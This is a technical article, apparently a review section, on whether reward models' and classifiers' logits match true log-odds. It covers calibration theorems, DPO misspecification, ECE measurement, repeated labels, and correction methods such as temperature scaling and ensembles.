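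A model can also order inputs correctly without being calibrated. For example, the logistic fit to the two uniform distributions never reverses the order of two inputs with different label probabilities, but it is miscalibrated.

The calibration and ordering claims together imply the log-odds claim if both hold exactly. Exact ordering means that all inputs with the same logit have the same label probability, and calibration then makes the logit equal to the log-odds of that probability.

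### When a small loss gap implies calibration

Minimising cross-entropy over a restricted class of models does not guarantee that the logit equals the true log-odds or that the predicted probabilities are calibrated. Under a certain condition, however, it does give calibration, even if the model is far from the truth.

Błasiok and colleagues first observe that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when there is no function $\kappa$ of the logit alone for which replacing each logit $t$ with $\kappa(t)$ lowers the expected loss. For example, if 60% of the inputs with a prediction of 0.7 have label 1, changing that prediction to 0.6 lowers the loss. If 70% do, 0.7 is already the best single prediction for those inputs, because cross-entropy is proper.

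Real networks can't represent every function $\kappa$, so the main theorem allows only simple adjustments $\kappa(t) = t + a(t)$. The change $a(t)$ must stay between $-4$ and 4, and it may vary by at most one unit for each unit of $t$. The post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment can lower the expected loss:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f) = R(f) - \inf_{\kappa} R(\kappa \circ f)$$

The theorem also needs a measure of calibration error. The obvious choice is the average difference between the prediction and the fraction of labels that are 1 at that prediction, but this can jump when the predictions barely change. Suppose one input always has label 0, another always has label 1, and they are equally common. Predicting 0.5 for both gives an average difference of 0, while predicting 0.499 and 0.501 gives 0.499. The theorem uses a smoother measure:

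$$\mathrm{CE}(f) = \sup_{w}\,\Bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \sigma(f(x)))\,w(f(x))\bigr]\Bigr|$$

Here $w$ is a weight between $-1$ and 1 that changes by at most 1/4 per unit of the logit. Because $w$ changes slowly, $\mathrm{CE}(f)$ measures errors that persist across nearby logits. If the model is calibrated, the errors average to zero at every logit, so $\mathrm{CE}(f)$ is 0.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that for any distribution and any model,

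$$2\,\mathrm{CE}(f)^2 \;\leq\; \mathrm{Gap}(f) \;\leq\; 4\,\mathrm{CE}(f)$$

The proof uses the fact that the loss $\ln(1+e^t) - yt$ is convex in $t$ and has a second derivative of at most $1/4$. For a weight $w$, let $c = \mathbb{E}[(y-\sigma(f))\,w(f)]$. Adding $b\,w(f)$ to every logit lowers the expected loss by at most $bc$, by convexity, and by at least $bc - b^2/8$, by the bound on the second derivative. Setting $b = 4c$ gives a reduction of at least $2c^2$, which proves the left inequality. Any permitted adjustment can be written with $b = 4$, so it lowers the loss by at most $4c$, which proves the right inequality.

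In the example of the two uniforms, the best permitted adjustment sets every logit between about $-0.9$ and $0.9$ to zero. A logit outside that range becomes twice its distance from the nearer end, with its sign kept, so 4.3 becomes 6.8. This lowers the expected loss from 0.424 to 0.382, a gap of 0.042 nats. The smooth calibration error is about 0.018, so by the theorem, the gap must lie between 0.0006 and 0.071. The average difference between predicted and true probabilities is much larger, about 0.118. The smooth measure is lower because $w$ can't switch quickly enough at $x = 1$, where overconfidence changes abruptly to underconfidence.

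The guarantee limits smooth calibration error to 0.01 only if the gap is very small, at most 0.0002 nats.

The theorem also constrains probabilities much more tightly than logits. The overconfident spam filter from the introduction has logits of 22 and $-22$ for emails whose label probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Its calibration error is 0.1, and moving each logit 4 units towards zero lowers the loss by 0.4 nats, which is the most the theorem allows. The calibration error and the loss reduction would be the same with logits of 220 and $-220$. A large calibration error therefore means that the logits are wrong, but it doesn't measure how far they are from the log-odds.

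### Why deep networks may qualify

Logistic regression can have a large gap because its class is not closed under these adjustments. If $wx + b$ is the logit, then $\kappa(wx+b)$ is usually not a linear function of $x$, so the model can't represent the improvement. A deep network can often represent it by adding a small layer. For the two uniforms, this formula computes the best adjustment:

$$\kappa(t) = 2\max(0,\,t-0.9) - 2\max(0,\,-t-0.9)$$

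Each maximum is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks, so two such units on top of the logistic model are enough.

Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this explains why some deep networks are well calibrated without special effort. If a simple adjustment would noticeably lower the test loss, further training or an extra layer would probably produce it. They prove a version of this argument for squared loss. Suppose training minimises the expected loss plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of complexity, and any permitted adjustment adds at most one unit. If some adjustment lowered the loss by more than $\lambda$, the adjusted model would have a lower total, so the original would not be the minimiser. The gap is therefore at most $\lambda$, and the smooth calibration error for squared loss is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

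Applying this theorem to real networks is heuristic, because nobody has proved that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves only a small gap on natural data. The analysis also assumes that training minimises the population risk, which sets aside the question of generalisation from finite samples. Błasiok and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for language models that see each training example once, but it poorly describes a network that fits every label in a small training set. On separable data, shrinking inflated logits would lower the test loss but raise the training loss, so minimising the training loss does not shrink them.

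The argument applies more directly to pointwise reward models than to comparison-trained ones. A pointwise model can pass its logit through another layer. A comparison-trained model must express its logit as $r(A) - r(B)$, and $\kappa(r(A)-r(B))$ is generally not a difference between two rewards unless $\kappa$ just rescales its input. In the earlier chain, judges prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $A$ to $C$, each with probability 0.7. If the three comparisons are equally frequent, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.58, 0 and $-0.58$, which predict probabilities of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.76. Replacing all three logits with 0.85 would correct the predictions, but no rewards can produce those differences, however deep the network is.

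Language models that answer questions in free text spread their confidence in an answer over many strings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group strings by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. A model's confidence in Paris is the total probability of all the strings in that group. They prove that this confidence is calibrated exactly when a certain family of adjustments can't lower the loss. One such adjustment lowers the probability of every string in the most likely group whenever the model's confidence in that group is 70%.

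To make this adjustment, the model has to change the probabilities of its first word. So before it has chosen how to phrase the answer, it needs to represent how likely it is to end up answering Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that pretraining finds such improvements when they are easy to learn. This predicts calibration for pretrained models that answer directly, but not necessarily for models that reason at length first, because they may not be able to predict what answer their reasoning will produce. Only the equivalence between calibration and the adjustments has a full proof. For the other steps in the argument, there are proofs of weaker, related statements.

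### Calibration within subgroups

The calibrated filter in the email example fails because it averages prize announcements with newsletters. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that predictions be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. As the subgroups become finer, this requirement approaches the log-odds claim.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, express it with auditors. An auditor is a function $c(x, q)$ between $-1$ and 1 that reads the input and the prediction $q(x)$. The model passes with tolerance $\gamma$ if every auditor in a chosen class satisfies

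$$\Bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x, q(x))\,(y - q(x))\bigr]\Bigr| \leq \gamma$$

In the email example, let $c$ be 1 for prize announcements, $-1$ for newsletters and 0 for everything else. The filter's prediction is 0.2 too low for prize announcements and 0.2 too high for newsletters. Each kind makes up a quarter of the mail, so the expectation is 0.1.

An auditor that finds an error can also be used to reduce it. If the expectation is $b$, adding $b\,c(x, q(x))$ to each prediction and clipping the result to $[0, 1]$ lowers the expected squared loss by at least $b^2$. If $n$ ReLU nodes compute the original prediction and $k$ nodes compute the auditor, a network with $n + k + 2$ nodes can compute the corrected prediction.

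Let $L_n$ be the lowest expected squared loss that any $n$-node network achieves. It lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as $n$ grows, so adding $k+2$ nodes can lower it by more than $\alpha$ for at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$. For every other $n$, a network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $L_n$ passes every $k$-node auditor with tolerance $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$. The theorem doesn't require $L_n$ to be close to the loss of the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues extend it to other proper losses, including cross-entropy.

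The networks would have to be very large for this guarantee to be useful. With 100-node auditors, a tolerance of 0.05 and exact minimisation, the theorem allows up to 40,800 exceptional sizes, so a size chosen at random from the first million would have at most about a 4% chance of being exceptional. But the tolerance limits the error multiplied by the group's share of the data. For a group that makes up 10% of inputs, a tolerance of 0.05 still permits an average error of 0.5 in probability. Reducing that error to 0.05 requires a tolerance of 0.005, which raises the limit on exceptional sizes to about 4 million.

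Penalising network size avoids the exceptional sizes entirely, by the same reasoning as the result on simple adjustments. The theorem still assumes unlimited data and nearly perfect minimisation, and it doesn't cover any particular training algorithm. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks".

### Same data and loss, different reward models

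Developers can also train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the comparison loss, but defines the reward of response $y$ to prompt $s$ through the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(s,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_0(y \mid s)}$$

The language model's parameters limit the forms this implicit reward can take. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that with unlimited comparisons, DPO performs a KL projection onto the rewards that the model can represent, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data.

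In their example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, so the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a constant.

Suppose almost every comparison is between the first and third responses, whose true gap is 1. The best fit then has $\beta\theta \approx 1$, which makes the implicit rewards 1, $-1$ and 0. These rewards imply that the first response beats the second 88% of the time, but the true rate is 27%. With $\beta = 1$, training lowers the policy's average true reward from 2 to about 1.85. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit is instead $\beta\theta \approx -0.43$, which correctly ranks the second response highest but wrongly puts the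 third above the first. The example shows that this failure is possible, but not how common it is in real language models, which have billions of parameters.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with the usual explicit kind, which computes a score from the network's final internal state. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same comparisons, the same loss and three random seeds. They then measured how often each reward model ranked the preferred response higher.

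One set of reward models was trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. The tests included new examples from the same dataset, reworded examples with similar content, and examples from other domains. For UltraFeedback, the reworded examples were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
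|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Other domains | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Other domains | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Two models that had both learned the true log-odds would rank every pair the same way, so the differences in accuracy mean that at least one kind of model had not learned them. The implicit models did much worse than the explicit ones on reworded mathematics, but did better by about 10 points when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code.

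Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness on reworded text to how implicit models learn about individual tokens. In their clearest theoretical case, the network's internal states are fixed and each response is a single token. The implicit reward gap between two tokens then depends only on their output weights, because the normalising term cancels. Training on a comparison changes only the output weights of the two tokens in it, so the gap between two unseen tokens stays at zero and the model's accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit model updates a single weight vector that it applies to every internal state, so it can rank unseen tokens correctly if their internal states are suitably similar to those of the training responses.

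A controlled experiment with longer responses gave an even larger difference. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four hand-written versions of each response. Both kinds of model scored 100% on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, far below chance. Training must therefore have lowered the implicit reward of paraphrased agreement relative to paraphrased disagreement.

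The team also tested the idea that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is generally much harder than checking one. The implicit model recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, but generated no correct cycles.

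Unlike the KL projection, these results come from finite training sets. In the single-token case, both kinds of model can fit the training data perfectly, so the difference between them comes from how each architecture generalizes to new responses.

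## Measured calibration of classifiers, language models and reward models

In theory, a trained model's logits can be too large, too small or about right, depending on the data, the model class and when training stops. Researchers check this by comparing the model's predictions with labels kept out of training. Most of these tests measure calibration, which only requires predicted probabilities to be right on average among inputs with the same score.

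### How a calibration test works

A reliability diagram sorts held-out examples into bins by predicted probability. For each bin, it plots the fraction of examples with label 1 against the average prediction, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the vertical distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar q_b\bigr|$$

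Here bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ examples, $\bar y_b$ is the fraction with label 1, and $\bar q_b$ is the average prediction. Suppose a filter predicts 0.9 for 600 emails, of which 480 are spam, and 0.2 for 400 emails, of which 100 are spam. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.08.

Small samples make the ECE too high, because taking the absolute value turns random noise in either direction into measured error. In a bin of $n_b$ predictions near $v$, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected gap of about $\sqrt{2v(1-v)/(\pi n_b)}$. With 1,000 test examples and predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, such a model's ECE averages about 0.03 with ten bins and about 0.10 with 100. Using fewer bins reduces this bias, but makes overconfident and underconfident predictions more likely to share a bin and cancel.

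The ECE is also a poor measure of errors in large logits. With ten equal bins, the top bin contains every prediction above 0.9, and so every logit above 2.20. If a model predicts 0.999 for inputs with a label probability of 0.99, the gap is only 0.009, although the logit is 2.3 too high. A separate bin for such predictions would need a lot of data. Even if 0.999 is correct, a sample of 1,000 labels has a 37% chance of containing no label 0.

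Preference datasets usually list the winning response first. If a tester keeps that order, the label is always 1, and the ECE only measures how far the predictions fall short of 1. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, avoids this by entering each pair twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed.

### What a second label adds

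Suppose a reward model predicts 0.7 for every pair in a test set. 70% of the labels will be 1 if judges prefer the first response with probability 0.7 in every pair, or if they always prefer the first response in half the pairs and prefer it with probability 0.4 in the other half. With one label per pair, the reliability diagram is the same in both cases, however large the test set. A tester could tell the cases apart only by finding a feature that separates the two halves.

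A second independent label for each pair makes the difference visible. Both labels are 1 for 49% of pairs in the first case and 58% in the second. More generally, if $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent labels for the same input,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-y_1)(q-y_2)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-\eta)^2\bigr]$$

For a fixed input, the two labels are independent and each has mean $\eta$, so the expected product is $(q-\eta)^2$. The left side uses only predictions and labels, so a tester can estimate the average squared distance between the predictions and the true label probabilities without knowing those probabilities. Wu and colleagues bounded this quantity for early-stopped gradient descent.

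Repeated labels can also be used to estimate how much of a model's squared error is unavoidable. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two labellers disagree with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$, so $\eta(1-\eta)$ averages 0.137 over their comparisons, and no model could have a lower expected squared error on them. The minimum cross-entropy is harder to estimate, because no fixed number of labels per pair gives an unbiased estimate of the entropy.

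*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four annotators. Four labels yield six products per response pair. If every pair were a coin flip and the model always predicted 0.5, the estimated mean squared distance would have a standard error of about 0.001. A dataset of this size can therefore test a reward model's probabilities on average and within large groups, such as pairs that differ greatly in length.

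The test cannot give the log-odds of a single pair. If $\eta = 0.8$, an estimate of the log-odds from four labels has a standard error of about 1.25, and there is a 41% chance that all four labels agree, in which case the best-fitting log-odds are infinite. The test also assumes that the four annotators judge independently and represent the population whose preferences matter.

### Image classifiers

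*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made miscalibration a standard concern. It compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The residual network was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%.

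They also tracked a similar network during training. Late in the run, its test loss rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Soudry and colleagues observed the same combination on CIFAR-10, where growing weights increased the loss on the examples the network still misclassified.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most recent image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Their calibration also deteriorated less on images unlike the training data. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained their better calibration, so the researchers concluded that architecture strongly affects it. Training a large network with cross-entropy therefore does not always make it overconfident. This is consistent with the theorem linking good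 calibration to the absence of simple adjustments that lower the loss.

### Language models before and after post-training

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy on the next token, but post-training often uses other objectives. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early measurement of calibration before and after post-training, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training with reinforcement learning.

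Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory of calibration by repeatedly sampling free-text answers from each model. Pretrained models were well calibrated across question-answering tasks. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke that calibration, and so did asking the model to reason before answering.

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.7, and Paris is correct for 70% of such questions. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, always answering Paris gets a higher average reward than answering Paris 70% of the time. The objective therefore pushes the probability of the best answer towards 1, even when the model has learned nothing new about whether that answer is correct.

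Training on comparisons can also distort a model's probabilities without any reward maximisation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in a simulation in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. A language model reads a description of a robot about to push a cube past an object it should not touch. It then assigns probabilities to twelve possible outcomes, nine of which involve a collision or a fall. The outcome depends on friction, control delay and a small position error, which the description omits. These factors have 80 equally likely combinations of values, so simulating all 80 gives the exact probability of each outcome.

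The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on these exact distributions. On unseen layouts, its predicted probability of a hazard was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it further on comparisons. In each comparison, a judge chose whichever of two candidate descriptions was closer to an outcome drawn from the simulation. The Bradley–Terry loss used the model's log probabilities as rewards. After this training, the model assigned 33% to 43% of its probability to outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulations.

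A smaller example shows why. Suppose a cube stops at the left or the right of a table, each with probability 0.5. In a comparison between "left" and "middle", the left candidate is closer if the cube stops at the left, and the middle candidate is closer if it stops at the right, so each wins half the time. The other two pairs also split evenly. The best Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives all three positions equal rewards, so each gets a probability of one third, even though the cube never stops in the middle. The model has the correct log-odds for which of two candidates is closer to the outcome, but these are not the log-odds for which candidate is the outcome.

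The comparisons contained enough information to avoid this. Shi and colleagues also trained on the same judgements with a loss that uses the judge's rule. This training maximises the total probability the model gives to all outcomes that would have led to the observed judgement, and it misplaced at most 1.4 percentage points of probability. More comparisons did not help the Bradley–Terry version, because its error comes from the minimum of its expected loss. Shi and colleagues had calculated that minimum before training, and it put an average of 37.9 percentage points on outcomes that never occurred.

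The distortion also affected decisions. With the safety threshold chosen before the comparisons, the robot rejected too many safe pushes and lost 3.2 points of utility per decision relative to the model whose training loss included the judge's rule. On conditions outside the training set, it lost 1.3 to 1.8 points. Choosing a new threshold recovered the lost utility but required the true probabilities that the comparisons were meant to replace. When the researchers removed the four of twelve outcomes that were physically impossible, about 29 percentage points of probability remained misplaced, but the average utility loss fell below one point.

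The experiment covers one task, one model and one judging rule, and human judges do not usually compare answers by how close each is to a hidden outcome. More generally, a model trained on comparisons has to be checked against the event those comparisons measure.

### Preference models at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) includes an early calibration test of reward models. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic grouped pairs of responses by their difference in score and plotted how often humans preferred the higher-scoring response. If the log-odds reading is correct, humans should prefer it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% of the time when the difference is 2.

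Models trained only on judgements of helpfulness were very well calibrated by this test. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, so humans preferred the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the scores implied. The researchers concluded that the scores faithfully represent preference probabilities, "at least on-distribution with the training set". That qualification matters for RLHF because training changes the responses the reward model has to score. They recommended collecting new comparisons as the language model improves.

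This is good evidence that training with cross-entropy on comparisons can produce score differences of about the right size, because it compares those differences with the human judgements the model is supposed to predict. But the curves average over all pairs with the same score difference, so they could hide an error like the calibrated AI judge's overvaluing of length.

### Reward models on RewardBench 2

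*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that gives a reward model four responses to each prompt. The test used the five categories in which only one response is correct: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus (whether the reward model detects off-topic answers). It left out a sixth category, in which several responses can be correct.

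The researchers evaluated every model on the benchmark's leaderboard that had been trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and published ECE values for the ten best calibrated, which include Llama and Skywork variants. They excluded two models trained by quantile regression because the scores have a different meaning. To turn four rewards into probabilities, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. The probability that response $i$ is best is

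$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

The formula in their appendix omits the exponentials. This is probably a mistake, because that version could give negative probabilities for models with negative scores. They pooled the predictions for all four positions and calculated the ECE with ten equal bins.

Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, and ranking the models by ECE gave an order similar but not identical to the leaderboard's. The correlation was strongest for safety and focus and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and focus allow degrees of quality that a model's confidence can track, whereas a small error can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong.

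Part of the correlation with accuracy may follow from how ECE is calculated. Suppose a model is always nearly certain of its first choice and is right with probability $a$. The first choice makes up a quarter of the pooled predictions and contributes $(1-a)/4$ to the ECE. The other three responses together contribute the same amount, so the ECE is $(1-a)/2$, half the error rate. Among models this confident, a lower ECE would simply mean higher accuracy. At the other extreme, a model that gives all four responses the same reward predicts 0.25 for each and has an ECE of zero.

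A more serious problem is that the benchmark has one correct answer for each prompt, while a comparison-trained reward model learns how often people prefer one response to another, which can differ from how often that response is correct. Suppose human judges prefer a correct answer to each of three wrong ones with probability 0.75, perhaps because the mistakes are hard to spot. A reward model that reproduces these preferences exactly has a reward gap of 1.10 between the correct answer and each wrong one, and gives the correct answer a Plackett–Luce probability of 0.5. It ranks the correct answer first every time, but its ECE on the benchmark is 0.25.

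RewardBench 2 therefore tests whether reward gaps can serve as log-odds of being the correct answer, not whether they are the log-odds of human preference. The former may be more useful to a developer who wants correct answers, but a model's reward gaps can have this property only to the extent that its training labels track correctness. Temperature scaling on the benchmark could lower the ECE while moving the gaps away from the log-odds of human preference.

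Moving from pairs to four responses creates another difficulty. Thies and colleagues prove that calibration on pairs and calibration on the top choice do not imply each other. In a variation on one of their examples, rewards are calibrated on pairs but not on the top choice. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses $A, B, C$, a third rank them $C, B, A$, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. Every pair is then an even split, which equal rewards predict correctly. But equal rewards also predict that each response is ranked first a third of the time, and only a sixth of the annotators rank $B$ first.

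In the study's other experiments, Thies and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair of items on two datasets, one of film ratings and one of German voters' rankings of political parties. They corrected each classifier's probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the scores. These classifiers gave the best-calibrated pairwise predictions, but calibration became poor when they fitted one Plackett–Luce score per item to the classifiers' probabilities. A reward model trained on comparisons is also restricted to one score per item.

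### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by a single number, the temperature $T$:

$$q_T(x) = \sigma\bigl(f(x)/T\bigr)$$

Engineers choose the temperature $T$ to minimise cross-entropy on held-out labels. A temperature above 1 makes the predictions less confident. For a comparison-trained reward model, temperature scaling divides every reward gap by $T$. The ranking of inputs stays the same, so accuracy does too.

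Guo and colleagues used the multi-class version, which divides all of a network's logits by $T$. It reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a language model trained with RLHF.

These results show that a uniform exaggeration of the logits can account for most of the measured error, but not that the corrected logits are right for individual inputs. In Sur and Candès's simulation with five examples per feature, a temperature of about 2.7 would nearly fix the calibration, but the true log-odds among inputs with the same fitted logit would still have a standard deviation of about 1.2.

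Temperature scaling also does little when the error comes from the model class. If the class allows a model's logits to be rescaled, the model with the lowest expected loss already has the best scale, so its optimal temperature is 1. In the earlier example of two overlapping uniform distributions, temperature scaling would leave the average probability error at 0.118. It also would not improve the Bradley–Terry model fitted to three responses whose preference log-odds do not add along a chain. Temperature scaling mainly corrects logits inflated by finite data or by a change in the objective.

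Turning a single reward into a probability requires more than a temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer before developers use Bradley–Terry scores to route requests or block unsafe responses. The layer needs labels for single responses, such as correct or incorrect. It must also account for the offset $c(s)$, which can vary between prompts. If a score of 3 means a good response to one prompt and a poor one to another, a layer that reads only the score can learn the average quality at 3, but that average will be wrong for both prompts.

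### Soft labels

Another approach changes the training labels. If $k$ of $m$ annotators prefer response $A$ to response $B$, a developer can use $k/m$ as a soft label and train on

$$-\frac{k}{m}\ln\sigma(\Delta) - \Bigl(1-\frac{k}{m}\Bigr)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The expected loss has the same minimum as with one label per pair, but the labels contain less noise. With one label, a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately pushes every gap towards infinity. With four labels and a true preference probability of 0.8, it does so only for the 41% of pairs on which the annotators agree. With ten labels, the figure is about 11%.

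In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human judgements for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Ordinary classifiers did not reproduce the pattern of human disagreement. Classifiers trained with the full distribution of judgements as soft labels matched that pattern more closely and generalised better to images from other sources.

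Soft labels cannot correct a loss whose minimum is in the wrong place. Shi and colleagues included the limiting case by training on the exact probability of every judgement instead of a sample. This removes the label noise but does not move the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, so the probability remains misplaced. Soft labels also pool the annotators, so with more votes they approach the pooled probability, which may not describe any group of annotators.

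Repeated labels also use up an annotation budget. A developer could spend 40,000 judgements on four labels for each of 10,000 pairs or on one label for each of 40,000. The first option gives a better estimate for each pair and lets the developer measure the distance from $\eta$. The second covers more differences between responses, and a model that shares information well between pairs may learn more from it. A developer could reasonably use single labels for most of the training data and repeated labels for the test set.

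### Training on absolute quality

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The model calculates the probability of preferring $A$ to $B$ as the chance that a rating drawn from $A$'s distribution exceeds one drawn from $B$'s. A second version also trains on the quality labels "bad", "normal" and "good", which correspond to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9.

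The researchers measured ECE on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, after grouping the ratings into these three tiers. They compared the tiers with labels that GPT-4o and humans had checked.

| Model, all with 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on preferences | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained on preferences and quality tiers | 90.9% | 5.2% |

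Training on tiers halved the remaining error, making the scores much more meaningful in absolute terms, but pairwise accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. The comparison does not include a Bradley–Terry model, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the rating distribution. Because the ECE is computed on quality tiers, it does not directly measure whether the predicted preference probabilities are right.

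The word "calibration" has another meaning in some work on reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) examines how reward models score answers that state high or low confidence. After correction, two reward models, based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, preferred low stated confidence for answers that judges had rejected. For answers that judges had chosen, the corrected models' preference was less clear. The correction can discourage a chatbot from claiming too much confidence, but the study does not test whether a reward gap equals the log-odds of a preference.

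### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

A reward model fitted to limited data could have learned different rewards with another random seed or another sample of comparisons. An ensemble estimates this uncertainty by training several models, while Bayesian methods estimate a distribution over the parameters of one model. Averaging the predicted probabilities can reduce overconfidence. If two models give reward gaps of 1 and 5, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.99, which average 0.86. Averaging the gaps first gives 3, which corresponds to a more confident probability of 0.95.

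*RewardUQ* takes the average of the rewards as its prediction and uses their spread to set upper and lower bounds. It compares two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian linear layer, and random dropout of network components in a model trained with DPO. The researchers trained these on public preference data and tested them on RewardBench. For base models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all the methods were similarly calibrated, with an ECE below 0.1. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 0.5 and were slightly overconfident farther from it.

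No method was consistently best by the study's combined measure of accuracy and confidence. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. A Bayesian layer or a small ensemble on top of a fixed network did much better when that network was already a trained reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

The researchers selected these models partly for good calibration, accepting only training settings that gave an ECE of at most 0.05 on a validation set. They also report an error below 0.01 for the upper and lower bounds, but that measure only penalises bounds that exclude the observed frequency. A model that gave every preference bounds of 0 and 1 would therefore have no error.

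The free offset also affects reward ensembles. If two members differ only by an offset of 100, they predict the same preferences, but the standard deviation of each response's reward across them is about 71. *RewardUQ* discourages such offsets with a penalty that keeps rewards near zero. Calculating the spread of the reward gap between two responses would avoid the problem, because the gap is the same for both members.

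*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. The reward model learned from only 60 comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. Their method, PreferenceEKF, estimates uncertainty along 200 directions in the space of network weights and updates the estimate after each comparison. The other four methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Gaussian approximation to the distribution over all weights, and random sampling of the last layer's weights.

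The researchers reported ECE and Brier scores for one of the twelve tasks, with three random seeds. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predictions. PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE and the second-lowest Brier score, behind an ensemble that chose which comparisons to request. Across all twelve tasks, PreferenceEKF and sampling the last layer had the smallest errors in the reliability diagrams.

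The paper describes the labels inconsistently, which makes these results harder to interpret. In the main text, the simulated annotator chooses according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, but in an appendix, the behaviour with the higher total reward always wins. Under the appendix's rule, every preference probability is 0 or 1, so greater confidence in a correct ranking is always an improvement. The test data also list the winner second in every pair and lack the swapped copies that *RewardUQ* adds.

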